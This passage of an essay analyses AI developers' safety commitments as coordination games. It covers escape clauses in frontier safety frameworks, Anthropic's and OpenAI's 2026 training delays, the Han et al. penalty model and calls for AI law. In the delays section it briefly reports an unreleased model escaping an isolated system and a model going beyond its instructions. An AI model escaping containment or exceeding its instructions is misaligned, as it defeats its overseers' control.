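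| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise is what a player in an assurance game would offer, because it requires Anthropic to hold back if the others do. The table doesn't cover the case that caused the change, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case.

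Anthropic is also easily released from the second promise. One careless competitor is enough, and the promise holds only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about all of them. If it has five such competitors and is 90 percent sure that each is careful, independently of the others, it can be only 59 percent sure that all five are. To reach 87.5 percent, the critical confidence in Aumann's game, it would need to be more than 97 percent sure of each. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in, and hopes that competitors will make their safety work easier to check.

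Other companies have similar escape clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company reduce its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, whether the company adopted the framework's measures depended partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

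OpenAI's condition that it stay more careful than the careless developer is a useful limit, since two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower their standards almost to its own. These clauses protect a company from being the only careful one, but they also let the least careful developer influence everyone's standards.

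### The delays of 2026

Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping its promise to pause, although no promise required the delay. It moved pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that the company plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own to make its model weights harder to steal.

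Self-interest explains much of this. Better security protects Anthropic's property. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had gone public eleven days before the announcement, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. With that much new money, it can afford to wait six weeks, and it has new shareholders who would suffer from a theft or an accident. A new Congress that may regulate AI also meets in January.

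The delay may still have been a sacrifice that signaled commitment. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks used up half of that lead. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed to the transfer of researchers as a further sacrifice. Another asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time refining them, as it might have done anyway. A third replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

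Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance that Anthropic would keep to a joint pause, and suppose a company that would keep to one had a 60 percent chance of making this delay. If a company that would break a pause had only a 10 percent chance of making the delay, the rival's estimate should rise to 72 percent. If the security and good publicity raised that company's chance to 40 percent, the estimate should rise only to 39 percent. Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay make the second case more plausible.

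The 14-day wait probably costs less, at least for now. If a new model makes research a fifth faster than the old one, a company that works with the old one for 14 days loses a little over two days. If the new model doubles the speed, the company loses a week. The wait will therefore become more expensive as AI does more of the research, which is when a promise to wait would be most valuable to others and most tempting to break. It concerns the use of models inside a laboratory, so rivals can't see whether Anthropic keeps it. The outside evaluators to whom Anthropic granted permanent access in September might be able to. (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that decision.)

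OpenAI also slowed down several times in 2026. In August it paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from an isolated system (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Deutscher reports that a few hours after Amodei's announcement in November, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

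The first two delays followed trouble with OpenAI's own models, and a developer gains little by selling a model that goes beyond its instructions. The November delays are more interesting because two close rivals slowed down at about the same time without a binding agreement or any inspection of each other. This could be the beginning of mutual restraint, or the two companies could be responding separately to the same incidents and political pressure.

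The companies chose each of these delays and could end them at any time. Anthropic's old promise would have required it to wait for as long as the safeguards were missing, which might have meant years for the highest levels. A company can estimate what it would lose by waiting six weeks, though "at least" six weeks leaves the total open. The evidence so far suggests that a leading company will wait for weeks when it also gains something from the delay, but it doesn't show that any company would wait a year while a rival kept training.

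### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that can choose to bind themselves to safety commitments. Two companies race for a large prize. A company that takes safety precautions needs 100 rounds to finish. A company that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but has a probability d of losing everything in a disaster. Companies copy whichever strategy earns more.

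The game depends on d. If we leave out the small profits earned along the way and set the payoff from joint care (C) at 1, the other payoffs are T = 3(1 − d), R = 1.5(1 − d) and S = 0. Before allowing for disaster, a lone racer gets three times as much as a company gets under joint care, because it takes the whole prize instead of half and finishes 1.5 times as fast.

| Chance of disaster (d) | Game | What companies do without promises |
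|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both are better off racing | Race |
| 33–67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Race |
| 67–78% | Assurance game, critical confidence above 50% | Race |
| Above 78% | Assurance game, critical confidence below 50% | Take care |

Punishing every company that skips safety would stop racing in the middle rows, but it could also stop racing in the top row, where racing counts as useful innovation in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let each company choose whether to promise not to skip safety. The promise takes effect only if both companies make it, and only a company that breaks it faces a penalty. A company that refuses to promise may race openly.

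Promises backed by penalties work well in the model. When the danger is low, most companies race and refuse to promise. When it is moderate, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish companies that break theirs, but to race if the other company will not promise. When the danger is high, companies take care even without a promise. The results are similar whether the other company or an outside institution imposes the penalty.

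A penalty slows both the cheat and the company that imposes it. In the favourable case, the cheat's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some companies make the promise and break it. Han and colleagues suggest that the penalty could come from a legal contract or from damage to the cheat's public reputation.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a company that skips safety in one round can be punished in the next, with no hidden breaches and no false alarms. If the favourable penalties instead start only when a breach is discovered, and then last for the rest of the race, a company that cheats undetected for the first 37 rounds still finishes before its careful rival. If an institution punishes the cheat and the rival loses no speed, the cheat has to stay hidden for just over 50 rounds to finish first.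 Penalties can make a promise hold in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if somebody detects the breach well before the race ends.

### Why some companies ask for law

Amodei has long hoped that competition would reward careful companies, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Attracting good recruits makes restraint more beneficial to a company, and may turn a safety measure that would have put it at a disadvantage into one worth adopting whatever its rivals do.

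This probably works for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy. It is less likely to support a long pause, since many talented researchers want to work on the strongest models. Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) also objects that Anthropic draws others into a faster race for superintelligence while encouraging them to be safer. He also worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want a job at Anthropic.

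Amodei now also wants laws, and argues that the big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His proposals would require developers to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The government would limit how fast AI could improve itself, and block models that crossed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

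In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. By September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with OpenAI staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that he raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rival laboratories, but that agreement might be hard to reach.

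A law with penalties, such as the fine described earlier, would remove much of that difficulty among American companies if a regulator could discover breaches. Anthropic would then need confidence in the regulator instead of strong evidence about every competitor. Evaluators embedded in the companies could tell the regulator more than the companies choose to report.

A company risks little by asking for a law, however, and the details of a bill can serve the company that asks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass a bill, though Trump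 has dismissed calls for regulation. Companies will then have to support or oppose specific limits that could bind them, which is harder to fake than a general request for rules.
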